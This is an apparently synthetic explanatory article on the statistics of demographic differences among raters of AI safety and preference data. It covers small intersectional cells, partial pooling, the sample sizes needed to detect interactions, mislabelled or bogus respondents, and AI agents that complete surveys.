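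To compare East Asian women with White men, we have to add up all the model terms that apply to them, including one for the phase of data collection. The sum is about −0.59 in phase 1, which covered part of the ratings in DICES-990, and about +0.02 in phase 3, which is DICES-350. So the results suggest an unusual gender gap among East Asian raters, but not that East Asian women are generally more lenient than White men.

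Ethnic groups differ in Homan and colleagues' simpler model, which enters the traits separately. South Asian raters are 1.12 higher than White raters (0.78 to 1.48), Indigenous raters 0.82 higher (0.21 to 1.44) and East Asian raters 0.64 lower (−1.01 to −0.27). These results contradict their further conclusion that effects of ethnicity emerge only in combination with other factors. The differences seem to disappear in the interaction model because the coefficient for an ethnic group there describes only the reference category, men in phase 1.

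### South Asian or living in India?

Homan and colleagues dropped country from their final models and instead added "South Asian" to the list of ethnicities. They acknowledge that the resulting variable mixes race, ethnicity and nationality. They report that the South Asian category contains 92 raters in India and five in the US, but their table of raters lists only 46 South Asians, and they do not explain the discrepancy. Raters in India make up 95% of the category by the first count, and 89% by the second if five of the 46 were in the US.

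No model can separate ethnicity from country with so little overlap. The positive estimate for South Asian women may reflect a gender gap in India, or how raters in India understood a US chatbot's conversations. Homan and colleagues suggest that South Asian women may have lacked cultural context for some of the conversations on which they disagreed most with other raters.

The overlap weakens another result even more. In the 2023 paper, South Asian raters had a 63% chance of calling a conversation safe in phase 1 but only an 11% chance in phase 3, a much sharper change than among White raters. But everyone in phase 3 lived in the US, so the 11% is based on at most five South Asian raters, who are being compared with a phase 1 group that lived almost entirely in India.

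### Ten Indigenous raters

The 2023 paper calls it striking that Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less were "3.12 times more likely" than White raters to report content as unsafe. The interval around that figure runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes both a modest effect in the opposite direction and a very large one in the stated direction. Such a wide interval is expected because the subset had only ten people.

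The result on severity is stronger because every Indigenous rater judged both mild and severe conversations. Each rater can be compared with themselves, so the strictness of these particular ten cancels out. Their sensitivity to severity could still be unusual, so Homan and colleagues also fitted a model that lets sensitivity vary from rater to rater. The interval widened slightly, from 0.07–0.39 to 0.03–0.43, but still excluded zero.

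This effect looks bigger in percentages than it is. An Indigenous woman's estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts called benign to 53% for extreme ones, whereas a White woman's rose by 11 points. The same shift in perception changes a percentage more when that percentage starts nearer 50%, and White raters started lower. If Indigenous raters were exactly as sensitive as White raters, their chance would still rise from 20% to about 39%.

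### Pulling small groups towards the average

Partial pooling is a common remedy for tiny cells. It pulls each cell's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the cell has fewer raters. Homan and colleagues' models pool raters and conversations this way, but not cells. Each combination of traits has its own coefficient, constrained only by a wide prior, the range of values assumed plausible before seeing the data. The study had only one non-binary rater, so its estimates for non-binary raters in several ethnic groups come almost entirely from the prior. Each is about zero, with an interval from roughly −3.2 to 3.2.

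Evans and colleagues give the formula for pooling cells. If $\bar y_c$ is the average in a cell and $\bar y$ is the overall average, the pooled estimate is

$$w\,\bar y_c + (1-w)\,\bar y, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_u^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the true cell averages, $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation between raters within a cell, and $n$ is the number of raters in the cell. The weight $w$ depends on how much cells really differ relative to how much a cell's average would vary by chance.

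Take a cell of ten raters whose average is 12 points above the overall average on a 100-point scale. Let the standard deviation be 15 points between raters and 5 points between cells, and suppose that each person has rated enough items for residual noise to be negligible. Then

$$w = \frac{25}{25 + 225/10} = 0.526$$

and the 12-point gap shrinks to 6.3. The variance of the pooled estimate is $w\sigma_u^2/n$, or 11.8, which gives a 95% interval from −0.4 to 13. Without pooling, the interval would be 2.7 to 21.3, and a researcher would probably report a significant difference.

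| Raters in the cell | Weight on their own data | Pooled gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 6.3 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 8.8 | 3.8 to 13.9 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 11.0 | 8.2 to 13.8 |

We can roughly apply pooling to the estimate of −0.78 for East Asian women. Homan and colleagues' seven interactions between ethnicity and being a woman vary somewhat more than their standard errors would produce by chance, which suggests a true standard deviation of about 0.25. With that value, the estimate shrinks to about −0.3, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.1. This calculation is only a guide because it ignores that all seven estimates share the same White comparison group. Still, the one interaction between ethnicity and gender whose interval excludes zero would probably have an interval that includes zero after pooling.

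Pooling makes estimates steadier, but it adds no raters and can hide a small group that differs from the rest. If the true gap in the ten-person cell were 12 points, the pooled interval would exclude zero in only 43% of studies, compared with 72% without pooling, but false alarms for a cell that doesn't differ would fall from 5% to under 1%. Pooling is more likely to hide real differences in minority groups, because they tend to have the smallest cells. Evans and colleagues advise researchers to check whether all the very small cells belong to one minority, since the model will pull that minority's estimates most strongly towards the average.

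### Why interactions need so many people

It takes far more raters to show that a gap differs between groups than to show that the gap exists. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives a rule of thumb for this. Suppose $N$ raters fall equally into four cells, women and men in each of two ethnic groups, and each rater's average has standard deviation $\sigma$ within a cell. The gap between women and men compares two halves of the sample:

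$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction is the gap in one ethnic group minus the gap in the other, so it uses four averages, each from a quarter of the sample:

$$SE_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average gap. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average gap. For example, if women scored 6 points higher than men in one ethnic group and 10 points higher in the other, the average gap would be 8 and the interaction would be 4. The ratio of effect to standard error is therefore a quarter as large for the interaction as for the average gap. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the average gap's ratio takes $4^2 = 16$ times as many people.

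In the invented study of the previous section, detecting a 5-point gap took about 284 raters, 142 in each group. Detecting a 2.5-point interaction would take about 4,500 in total, more than any of the seven main datasets has. A study with 80% power to detect the gap has only 10% power to detect the interaction, and the estimates of the interaction that reach significance will on average be more than three times too large.

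The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. If the interaction is as large as the average gap, the factor is 4. If the gap is 40 points in one group and zero in the other, the interaction is twice the average gap, and detecting it takes no extra people. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern for medical experiments with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes 664 people, one of 0.3 takes 2,656, and one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

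Homan and colleagues' estimate for East Asian women implies a large interaction, since the gender gap reverses among East Asian raters. An interaction that large would be relatively easy to detect if it were real, but statistically significant estimates from small studies also tend to be implausibly large.

Researchers sometimes test each group separately instead of testing the difference between groups. They find a significant gender gap among Black raters but not among White raters, and conclude that the gap depends on ethnicity. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this among the reasons why underpowered studies of interactions seem to work. If the gap is 9 points in one group and 5 in the other, each with a standard error of 4, only the 9-point gap is significant. The difference between the gaps is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, so it is not significant evidence of an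 interaction.

### Measuring all the interactions together

When there are dozens of cells, estimating how much interaction there is overall can be more informative than testing each combination. Multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), a method from public health research, does this with two models. The first has only a random term for each cell and gives the share of the variance that lies between cells. The second adds a term for each trait, so the cell terms capture only the interactions, which the separate traits cannot explain.

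Suppose raters are grouped into cells by their combination of age, gender and ethnicity, and the standard deviation is 15 points between raters in the same cell and 5 points between cells. Cells then account for 25/250, or 10%, of the total variance. If adding age, gender and ethnicity to the model as separate terms reduces the standard deviation between cells to 2 points, the variance between cells falls from 25 to 4. The separate traits therefore explain 84% of the variance between cells, and interactions explain the other 16%, which is less than 2% of the total variance. If each person gives several ratings, the analyst must also average each person's ratings first or add terms for raters and items.

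*Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement* (Prior, Evans and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the test scores of about 91,000 London pupils aged 11 and 71,000 aged 16, grouped into 144 cells. Scores differed substantially between cells, but mainly because separate disadvantages added up. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) reports that in most applications the share of variance between cells is below 10%, and often below 5%. *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* (Humbert, 2024) used a survey of over 42,000 people on gender-based violence in research organisations, and found no significant relation between the number of cells and the share of variance between them.

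None of these studies concerns ratings of AI, where interactions could be more important. Researchers also disagree on what the method shows about intersectional disadvantage. According to *Understanding unequal ageing*, Lizotte and colleagues have raised concerns that Evans and colleagues call unfounded. A small remaining variance does not make any cell unimportant, because a Black woman can face two separate disadvantages whether or not they interact.

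### Recruiting for the cells

For the DIVE image dataset, Rastogi and colleagues avoided having too few people in each group by recruiting 23 to 25 raters for each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. After quality checks they kept 637 people, about 21 per combination. Making the groups equal in size also keeps the traits from being correlated, so a difference between ethnic groups can't arise merely because one group is younger.

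This is a much better design than DICES for studying combined traits, but 21 is still a small number. If DIVE's raters varied as much as those in the invented study and each rated 50 images, the study would have 80% power to detect an overall gap of 3.4 points between women and men on a 100-point scale. For the same power, the difference in this gap between Black and White raters would have to be about 11 points, and a gap between two single cells would have to be about 13.

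Rastogi and colleagues mostly compared groups by how much their members agree. They divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black Gen Z raters scored 1.38 and Black millennials 1.29. Of the 31 groups defined by two traits, these were the only two that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They write that groups defined by three traits are more cohesive than broader ones, but their published tables of cohesion stop at pairs of traits. Narrower groups don't always agree more. In the oldest age group, Latinx raters and East Asian raters each scored 0.83, meaning members of each group agreed less with each other than with outsiders.

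The result for younger Black raters is the most credible intersectional finding in the DIVE data. Each of those two groups has about 42 people, four times as many as Homan and colleagues' Indigenous group. The result does not show that younger Black raters are stricter, because a group's members can agree closely with each other and still have an ordinary average. It also does not show that they are more cohesive than older Black raters, who scored 1.06, because that would require a direct test of the difference.

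Rastogi and colleagues divide raters into 30 small groups by ethnicity, gender and age, and report how the groups' ratings correlate. Black men in the oldest age group had the lowest average correlation with the other groups, and young South Asian women had the highest. Some group would come last even if the groups did not really differ, so the ranking needs uncertainty intervals before anyone reads much into it.

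### Why study small groups at all?

If developers stopped asking about small groups because of these limits, they would never learn about harms that only those groups can see. Homan and colleagues give the example of dog whistles, which are racist messages in seemingly innocent language. A rater without the relevant experience may find such a message completely safe, and adding more raters who lack that experience won't help to detect the harm.

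One rater can be enough to identify a harmful response. If an Indigenous rater explains that a chatbot has used a slur, for example, the developer can look up the word. But ten Indigenous raters are too few to establish whether Indigenous people in general are more sensitive to unsafe content.

Gelman advises researchers to stop expecting statistically significant interactions from studies that can barely detect the main effects, but not to ignore interactions or assume that they are zero. A wide interval for a small group is still worth publishing, because later researchers can combine it with their own data. Homan and colleagues suggest having more raters judge fewer items each when money is short.

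## Are the demographic labels correct, and whom do the raters stand for?

The interval around a small group's average accounts for chance in which members of the group took part. It doesn't account for raters wrongly listed as members, or for systematic differences between members who took part and those who never signed up. Better information about the raters can correct wrong labels, but the answers of people who never took part would still be missing.

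### How a few wrong labels can fill a small group

Suppose that 1,000 people rate AI responses, and 20 of them belong to a small ethnic group. All 20 tick the right box, but 1% of the other 980 also tick it by mistake. About 30 people then appear to belong to the group, and about 10 of them, or 33%, are mislabelled. If the group made up half of the sample, the same error rate would mislabel only about 1% of the people who appear to belong to it.

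In general, if a group's true share of the sample is $p$ and a share $e$ of outsiders tick its box, the mislabelled share of the apparent group is

$$q = \frac{e(1-p)}{p + e(1-p)}$$

Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between members and outsiders, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the mislabelled raters' average and that of the other outsiders. The gap in the data will be

$$(1-q)\,\Delta + q\,\delta$$

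If the mislabelled raters answer like other outsiders, $\delta$ is zero and the gap shrinks by a third. But people who carelessly tick the wrong box may well rate carelessly too. The table shows what happens on a 100-point harm scale if correctly labelled outsiders average 30.

| How the mislabelled raters answer | Their average | Observed gap if the true gap is 12 | Observed gap if there is no true gap |
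|---|---|---|---|
| Like other outsiders | 30 | 8.1 | 0 |
| At random | 50 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Always "not harmful" | 0 | −1.8 | −9.9 |

Hiring more raters would shrink the standard error but still leave a third of them mislabelled, so the wrong estimate would look more certain.

The large group has careless raters too, but they barely affect its average. If 49 of the 980 outsiders are careless and one in five of them ticks the small group's box, careless raters make up 33% of the small group and 4% of the large one.

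When raters choose between two responses, those who pick carelessly pull their group's average towards 50%. Suppose that members of a group pick the more cautious response 80% of the time and outsiders pick it 70% of the time. If a third of the raters labelled as members are mislabelled and pick at random, the labelled group will pick the cautious response about 70% of the time, and the real difference of 10 percentage points will disappear.

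### Bogus respondents

Opinion pollsters have good evidence that careless respondents end up concentrated in particular demographic groups. People choose to join opt-in polls, usually for a small reward, much as raters do on crowd platforms. Some of them, known as bogus respondents, make no effort to answer truthfully. In a 2022 experiment reported in Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 24% of respondents who said they were Hispanic also claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which practically no American has, compared with 2% of the others.

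Such respondents can produce an apparent gap between groups. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of US adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked the same question of a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared opt-in estimates with benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys, on 25 variables. The errors differed greatly by group:

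| Group, as reported by respondents | Average error in opt-in samples, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 11.2 |
| Aged 30–64 | 7.5 |
| Aged 65 and over | 2.6 |
| Hispanic | 10.8 |
| Black, not Hispanic | 7.2 |
| White, not Hispanic | 5.8 |

In randomly recruited panels, even the least accurate groups had average errors below 4 points. Many opt-in respondents gave very implausible combinations of answers. About 0.1% of US adults received three or four of the government benefits covered by the survey, but between 15% and 18% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had. The error for people over 65 may be low partly because respondents picked their year of birth from a list with recent years at the top, so anyone clicking quickly would have been recorded as young.

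Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, suggests that insincere people claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers often look for those groups. They may also say they are Hispanic simply because surveys often ask this as a yes-or-no question and they say yes to most things. So these results don't mean that young or Hispanic people are poor respondents.

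Mercer tried three ways of removing bogus respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults, including a set of four trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station (10% said yes). 18% of respondents failed at least one, and the failure rate was 22 percentage points higher among people who said they were Hispanic than among non-Hispanic White respondents. On 13 questions with randomised answer order, respondents favoured whichever option came first by an average of 7 points, or 12 points among Hispanic respondents. Removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced these figures to 3 and 5 points. If a study that asks raters to compare AI responses always put the more cautious one first, bogus respondents could make Hispanic raters look more cautious than others.

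Checking identities worked less well. Mercer asked respondents for their names and addresses and kept only those who matched a commercial voter database. This raised the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, a sign of bogus answering, from 7% to 12%. About half of all respondents had declined to give their details, and most of those were answering carefully, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched.

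The respondents in Mercer's survey came from a marketplace that many companies use to find survey-takers. Platforms that recruit their own participants, such as Prolific, probably have fewer bogus respondents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon et al., 2026), a study of 5,200 respondents, found better data on such platforms than on marketplaces, although Prolific funded the work and employs Gordon. But if a group makes up 2% of a sample and just 1% of everyone else is wrongly labelled as belonging to it, about a third of the people with that label are mislabelled.

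Removing careless raters should also remove some wrong demographic labels. Aroyo and colleagues, for example, removed DICES-350 raters who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same rating. But according to Mercer, such checks miss most bogus respondents.

### Misstating a trait to get paid

Some people misstate their traits on purpose. Researchers who want a particular group often ask a screening question and pay only those who qualify. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which a substantial number of participants misrepresented themselves to meet such criteria. Some had read the criteria in the study itself, while others worked them out after being excluded earlier.

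When a group is rare, most participants in a study of it can be impostors even if nearly everyone answers the screening question honestly. Suppose 1,000 people see a study that is open only to a group that 20 of them belong to. If all 20 join and 5% of the other 980 lie to get in, the study has 49 impostors, who make up 71% of its participants. Wessling, Huber and Netzer estimated that up to 80% of Mechanical Turk participants misrepresent themselves to qualify for a study, and found the problem particularly serious for rare populations.

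If people can guess which traits are in demand, recruiting extra raters for small intersectional cells can fill those cells with people who misstate their traits. The DICES-350 raters reported their demographics after finishing the task. Asking afterwards avoids making people think about their identity while they rate, but it won't expose someone who misstated a trait to get in and then repeats the false answer. It is safer to ask about traits in an earlier survey that pays everyone, and then invite people based on their answers.

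Country labels have a similar problem. Saakyan and colleagues warn that raters with several nationalities may report the one that earns the highest wages. That nationality is true but may be a poor guide to the culture the rater grew up in, so Saakyan and colleagues prefer to use country of birth. Other workers conceal where they live. In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman blamed a period of poor Mechanical Turk data on workers abroad who hid their location using server farms. Their evidence comes from CloudResearch, a company that sells tools for blocking such workers. If they are right, some raters labeled "US" in older datasets were not in the US.

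### Answers from AI

The spread of language models has added new kinds of false answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, separate people who use a chatbot for help from AI agents that complete surveys themselves. They also distinguish an agent that a person sends to one survey from an agent that keeps up an account on a platform without human help. The political scientist Sean Westwood had shown in 2025 that an agent could complete surveys without failing standard quality checks. Rothschild and colleagues reply that this doesn't show agents can survive for long on platforms that track their members. (One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

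An agent has no age or ethnicity, so its demographic label describes nobody. Estimates of the share of respondents who are agents vary widely. Gordon and colleagues flagged between 11% and 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as agents, and at most 1% on each of nine other platforms. The flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than those of language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another 2026 study, found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for detecting AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person.

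The different tests may explain part of the disagreement. Gordon's detection tool checks the survey-taker's software environment, so it could miss a person who copies answers from a chatbot in another window. In pilot tests, it correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific has not let outside researchers examine the tool. Gordon also told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

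Some crowd workers use chatbots to answer questions. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 said they had seen answers from language models. They also cite a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using such models for open-ended questions. Raters may be less tempted to do so because rating takes less effort than writing, but misuse is harder to detect in ratings. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that most detectors look for patterns in writing style, which a score from 1 to 5 doesn't have.

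Advice from an AI system can change a rater's judgment even when the rater makes the final decision. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. Those who saw a language model's suggestions followed them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster.

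If a third of the raters in each of two groups copied scores from the same chatbot, the gap between the groups would shrink by a third. Unequal use can also create a gap where there was none. Suppose that younger and older raters would both give average harm scores of 30 on their own, and that the chatbot's scores average 45. If 30% of the younger raters and 10% of the older ones copy it, the younger group will average 3 points higher only because more of them used the chatbot.

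### Who signs up and who answers

Even if every label is correct, raters may not be typical of their demographic group. People on crowd platforms choose to do small online jobs for money, and each study's entry conditions narrow the pool further. The DIVE dataset, for example, set conditions on language, education and willingness to see harmful content. A Black rater who met them may judge images differently from a Black adult who would never have signed up.

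An opt-in sample that is accurate overall may still be inaccurate for its smaller groups. *Getting the Race Wrong*, a study of Black voters in opt-in polls, notes that earlier accuracy checks mostly covered the whole population, where White respondents dominate the result because there are more of them. A sample that spans several countries can still be culturally narrow. In one of the eight safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, 97% of raters came from a single cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values.

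Quality checks can make a sample less representative. A research brief from NORC, a US survey organisation, cites warnings that very strict exclusion rules may remove genuine groups whose members are prone to lapses of attention. Researchers who tighten their checks to exclude impostors may therefore also lose real members of the groups they most want to study.

Analysts also lose raters who decline to state a trait. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) reused the POPQUORN ratings but left out annotators who declined to give demographic information. If a fifth of a group's raters decline and their average is 10 points below the others', dropping them raises the group's average by 2 points. In Homan and colleagues' analysis of the DICES data, 44 raters gave no ethnicity, more than four times the number who identified as Indigenous.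 If a few of the 44 were Indigenous, including them in that group could have changed its results considerably.

Mercer found that people who refused to give their names and addresses were less likely to be poor raters than those who agreed. Of those who refused, 3% said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. People may have other reasons for withholding their ethnicity, but before dropping those who declined, analysts should at least compare their ratings with everyone else's.

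### Categories that merge unlike people

A correct label can still be too broad. DICES-350 has a single "Asian" category with 21 raters. Homan and colleagues' simpler model put South Asian raters 1.12 units nearer to "unsafe" than White raters and East Asian raters 0.64 units further from it. An "Asian" group with equal numbers of each would therefore average only 0.24 units nearer to "unsafe" than White raters, a much smaller difference than either subgroup's. Part of the contrast between South and East Asian raters may reflect country instead of ethnicity, but a merged category would hide it either way.

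The same word can also cover different people in different countries. In Britain, "Asian" commonly refers to people with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while in the US it often brings to mind people of East Asian descent. Suppose South Asian raters average 40 and East Asian raters average 30 in both countries. If the "Asian" raters in a study are 80% South Asian in Britain and 30% South Asian in the US, the British group will average 38 and the American group 33. The study would report a 5-point difference between countries even though neither ethnic group's average differs between them.

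Splitting categories avoids this but leaves fewer raters in each. It still makes sense to collect detailed answers, because researchers can pool or merge them later but can't recover a distinction that the questionnaire never recorded.

### What reweighting can repair

Poststratification corrects a sample in which some kinds of people are too common. The analyst divides the raters into cells, such as levels of education, and weights each cell's average by its known share of the population. For a group $g$ with cells $k$, the estimate is

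$$\hat\mu_g = \sum_k P_{gk}\,\bar y_{gk}$$

where $\bar y_{gk}$ is the average rating in a cell and $P_{gk}$ is the share of the group's real population that belongs to that cell.

Suppose a group has 100 raters. The 80 with a degree average 30 points, and the 20 without one average 40, so the plain average is 32. If only 35% of the group's population has a degree, the corrected estimate is 0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 40 = 36.5. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 20 people carry 65% of the weight. If the standard deviation between raters is 15 points within each education level, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.3, about the same as for a simple random sample of 44 people.

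The method assumes that the raters in each cell resemble everyone else in that cell. Suppose that half of group A and a tenth of group B have been harassed online. In both groups, people who have been harassed would give an average harm rating of 50, and the others would give 30. The true averages are 40 and 32, a gap of 8 points. If people who have been harassed are half as likely as the others to sign up for a study of harmful content, they make up only a third of group A's raters and about a twentieth of group B's. The raters' averages are then 36.7 and 31.1, and the gap shrinks to 5.6 points.

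If harassment is equally common at every age and education level within each group, weighting by age and education leaves the gap at 5.6. The bias arises because harassment is more common in one group, even though the same rule determines who signs up in both. An analyst could correct the bias by asking raters about harassment, but would also need to know how common it is in each population. Censuses don't record most of the experiences that might affect a rating.

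Mercer's election results show that a sample can still be unrepresentative after weighting. Mercer surveyed people just after the 2024 US presidential election and weighted the sample to match the adult population on age, gender, education, race and region. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48% each, close to Trump's actual win by about 2 points. Removing people who failed the trap questions put Harris 3 points ahead, and the automated screening system put her 6 ahead. Even after weighting, the genuine respondents seem to have included too many Harris supporters, an error that bogus respondents had hidden by claiming to have voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew survey about the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to nearly everything had mostly claimed a vote for Joe Biden, so bogus respondents may simply name the winner.

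Wrong labels can make reweighting harmful. If a third of the apparent Hispanic raters are impostors and the sample has too few Hispanic raters, weighting the group up to its population share also gives the impostors more influence. Pew Research Center therefore sees little reason to expect the usual adjustments to work until researchers get better at detecting bogus respondents. Recruiting people at random from a list of addresses keeps most impostors out, but the people who accept tend to be unusually engaged in politics and civic life.

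## Could the gap come from attention, skill or use of the scale?

Two groups with the same values can give different ratings, even if every label is correct and every sample is representative. One group may understand the text less well, read it more hastily or use the numbers on the scale differently. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers. They list five sources of problems: error, ambiguity, impossible tasks, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. Problems from different sources can look the same in the finished data but need different remedies. Clearer instructions, for example, reduce ambiguity but don't help when raters understand the question and disagree about the answer.

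### Paths from group to rating

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| Group → experience → values → rating | People who have been harassed online object more to threats |
| Group → language or familiarity → understanding → rating | A rater doesn't know an idiom and misses the insult in it |
| Group → time or effort → care → rating | Raters who depend on the pay hurry through more tasks |
| Group → device → what the rater sees → rating | A phone screen cuts off the end of a long answer |
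| Group ← recruitment batch → task → rating | A batch with a different questionnaire contains most of one group |

A gap between two groups' ratings supports the claim that they want different things only if it comes from a difference in values. Gaps with other causes can still matter to a developer. If raters who speak English as a second language misread a chatbot's joke, some of the chatbot's users may misread it too, but the remedy is clearer writing.

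Raters' consistency doesn't show which path produced the gap. Chew and colleagues give the example of a claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. One annotator marks it true both times they rate it, and another, who knows less medicine, marks it false both times. Here we know one of them is wrong. If the question were whether a remark is offensive, the same pattern would look like a difference in values.

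The two DICES datasets show how a recruitment batch can affect the results. Raters answered 24 safety questions about each conversation in DICES-990 and 16 in DICES-350, and Aroyo and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if a rater answered "yes" to any of them. Suppose raters see nothing wrong with a conversation but click "yes" by mistake on 2% of questions. Their answers will then count it as unsafe 28% of the time with 16 questions and 38% of the time with 24. All the raters in India answered the longer questionnaire, so an analyst who pools the two datasets needs to include a term for the batch, as Homan and colleagues did.

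### When some raters answer at random

Suppose that groups A and B agree about every item, but 10% of group A and 30% of group B flag items at random, half the time. If a share $p$ of attentive raters would flag an item and a share $c$ of the group answers at random, the observed rate is

$$(1-c)\,p + \frac{c}{2}$$

and the false gap between the groups is

$$(c_A - c_B)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)$$

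| Attentive raters who would flag the item | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 78% | +8 points |
| 70% | 68% | 64% | +4 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 14% | 22% | −8 points |

If group B answers at random more often than group A, group A would seem stricter in a study of mostly severe items and more lenient in a study of mostly mild ones. In a dataset with both kinds, group B would seem less sensitive to severity. Researchers can look for this pattern by plotting the gap between the groups against the share of all raters who flagged each item. If one group is generally stricter, the gap should keep the same sign throughout, whereas random answers make it change sign near 50%.

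However, careless raters don't always answer at random. If they clicked "safe" on everything, the rates on the 70% item would be 63% and 49%, and those on the 10% item would be 9% and 7%. Group A would look stricter on both. If other groups had more such raters than the Indigenous group, this could also contribute to Homan and colleagues' finding that Indigenous raters respond more strongly to severity. Homan and colleagues tried to remove these raters, which makes this less likely.

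As the previous section showed, random picks between two answers pull a group's choices towards 50%. If 70% of attentive raters in both groups prefer the more cautious answer, group A will choose it 68% of the time and group B 64%. The log-odds, which a reward model would learn from, fall from 0.85 to 0.75 for group A and 0.58 for group B.

Comparisons with an obvious answer can expose the problem. If one of two responses is gibberish, attentive raters will choose the other, and random pickers will get it wrong half the time. Group A will therefore make 5% errors and group B 15%, and doubling these figures gives the shares who answer at random. The analyst can then correct group B's rate of 64%:

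$$\frac{0.64 - 0.15}{1 - 0.30} = 0.70$$

The correction assumes that raters are as careless on the real comparisons as on the obvious ones. It also multiplies the standard error by at least 1.4, because only 70% of group B's answers carry any information.

### A test with right answers

One part of POPQUORN measured performance instead of opinion. Pei and Jurgens asked 459 people to answer about ten questions each by highlighting words in a passage. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by how well the highlighted words matched a reference answer. About 30% of the questions had no answer in the passage. Although the task was largely objective, scores varied with the rater's background.

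The regression has a random term for the question but none for the rater, so it ignores the design effect. With ten answers per person, the design effect is $1 + 9\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of variance between raters. The table shows how large $\rho$ would have to be to make each result non-significant.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Significance disappears if the share of variance between raters exceeds |
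|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino against Asian | −0.149 | 32% |
| Aged 50–54 against 18–25 | +0.116 | 34% |
| Black against Asian | −0.092 | 12% |
| White against Asian | −0.062 | 3% |
| Graduate degree against high school | +0.060 | 22% |
| Women against men | −0.031 | 5% |

People differ a good deal in how well they read, and the results for women and for White raters probably don't hold once we account for that. The results for Hispanic raters, graduates and people in their early fifties are more likely to hold.

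Even a real difference in these scores would not purely reflect skill. When Pei and Jurgens checked 50 imperfect answers, they found that raters had mostly located the right passage but highlighted more text than the reference answer included. In 8 of the 50, the reference answer was wrong and the rater's was correct. Pei and Jurgens suggest that unequal education and opportunity may explain the racial differences, but say they can't test this with their survey.

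If groups can differ on a task with right answers, they could differ in care or comprehension on a rating task as well. But carelessness doesn't easily explain POPQUORN's own rating gaps. The reference group's average offensiveness rating was about 2 on a five-point scale, and random answers average 3, so a group with more random answers should score higher. Black raters did score 0.18 higher than Asian raters, but for random answers to explain all of that, the share of raters answering at random would have to be about 18 percentage points larger among Black raters. Hispanic raters, who did worst on the reading task, scored 0.41 *lower* on offensiveness. (Different people did the two tasks, so this compares groups, not individuals.)

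### Do some groups contradict themselves more?

Researchers can also check whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues did this with PRISM and PluriHarms in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same model's identical answers to identical prompts at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so we can't use them to estimate how common such contradictions are.

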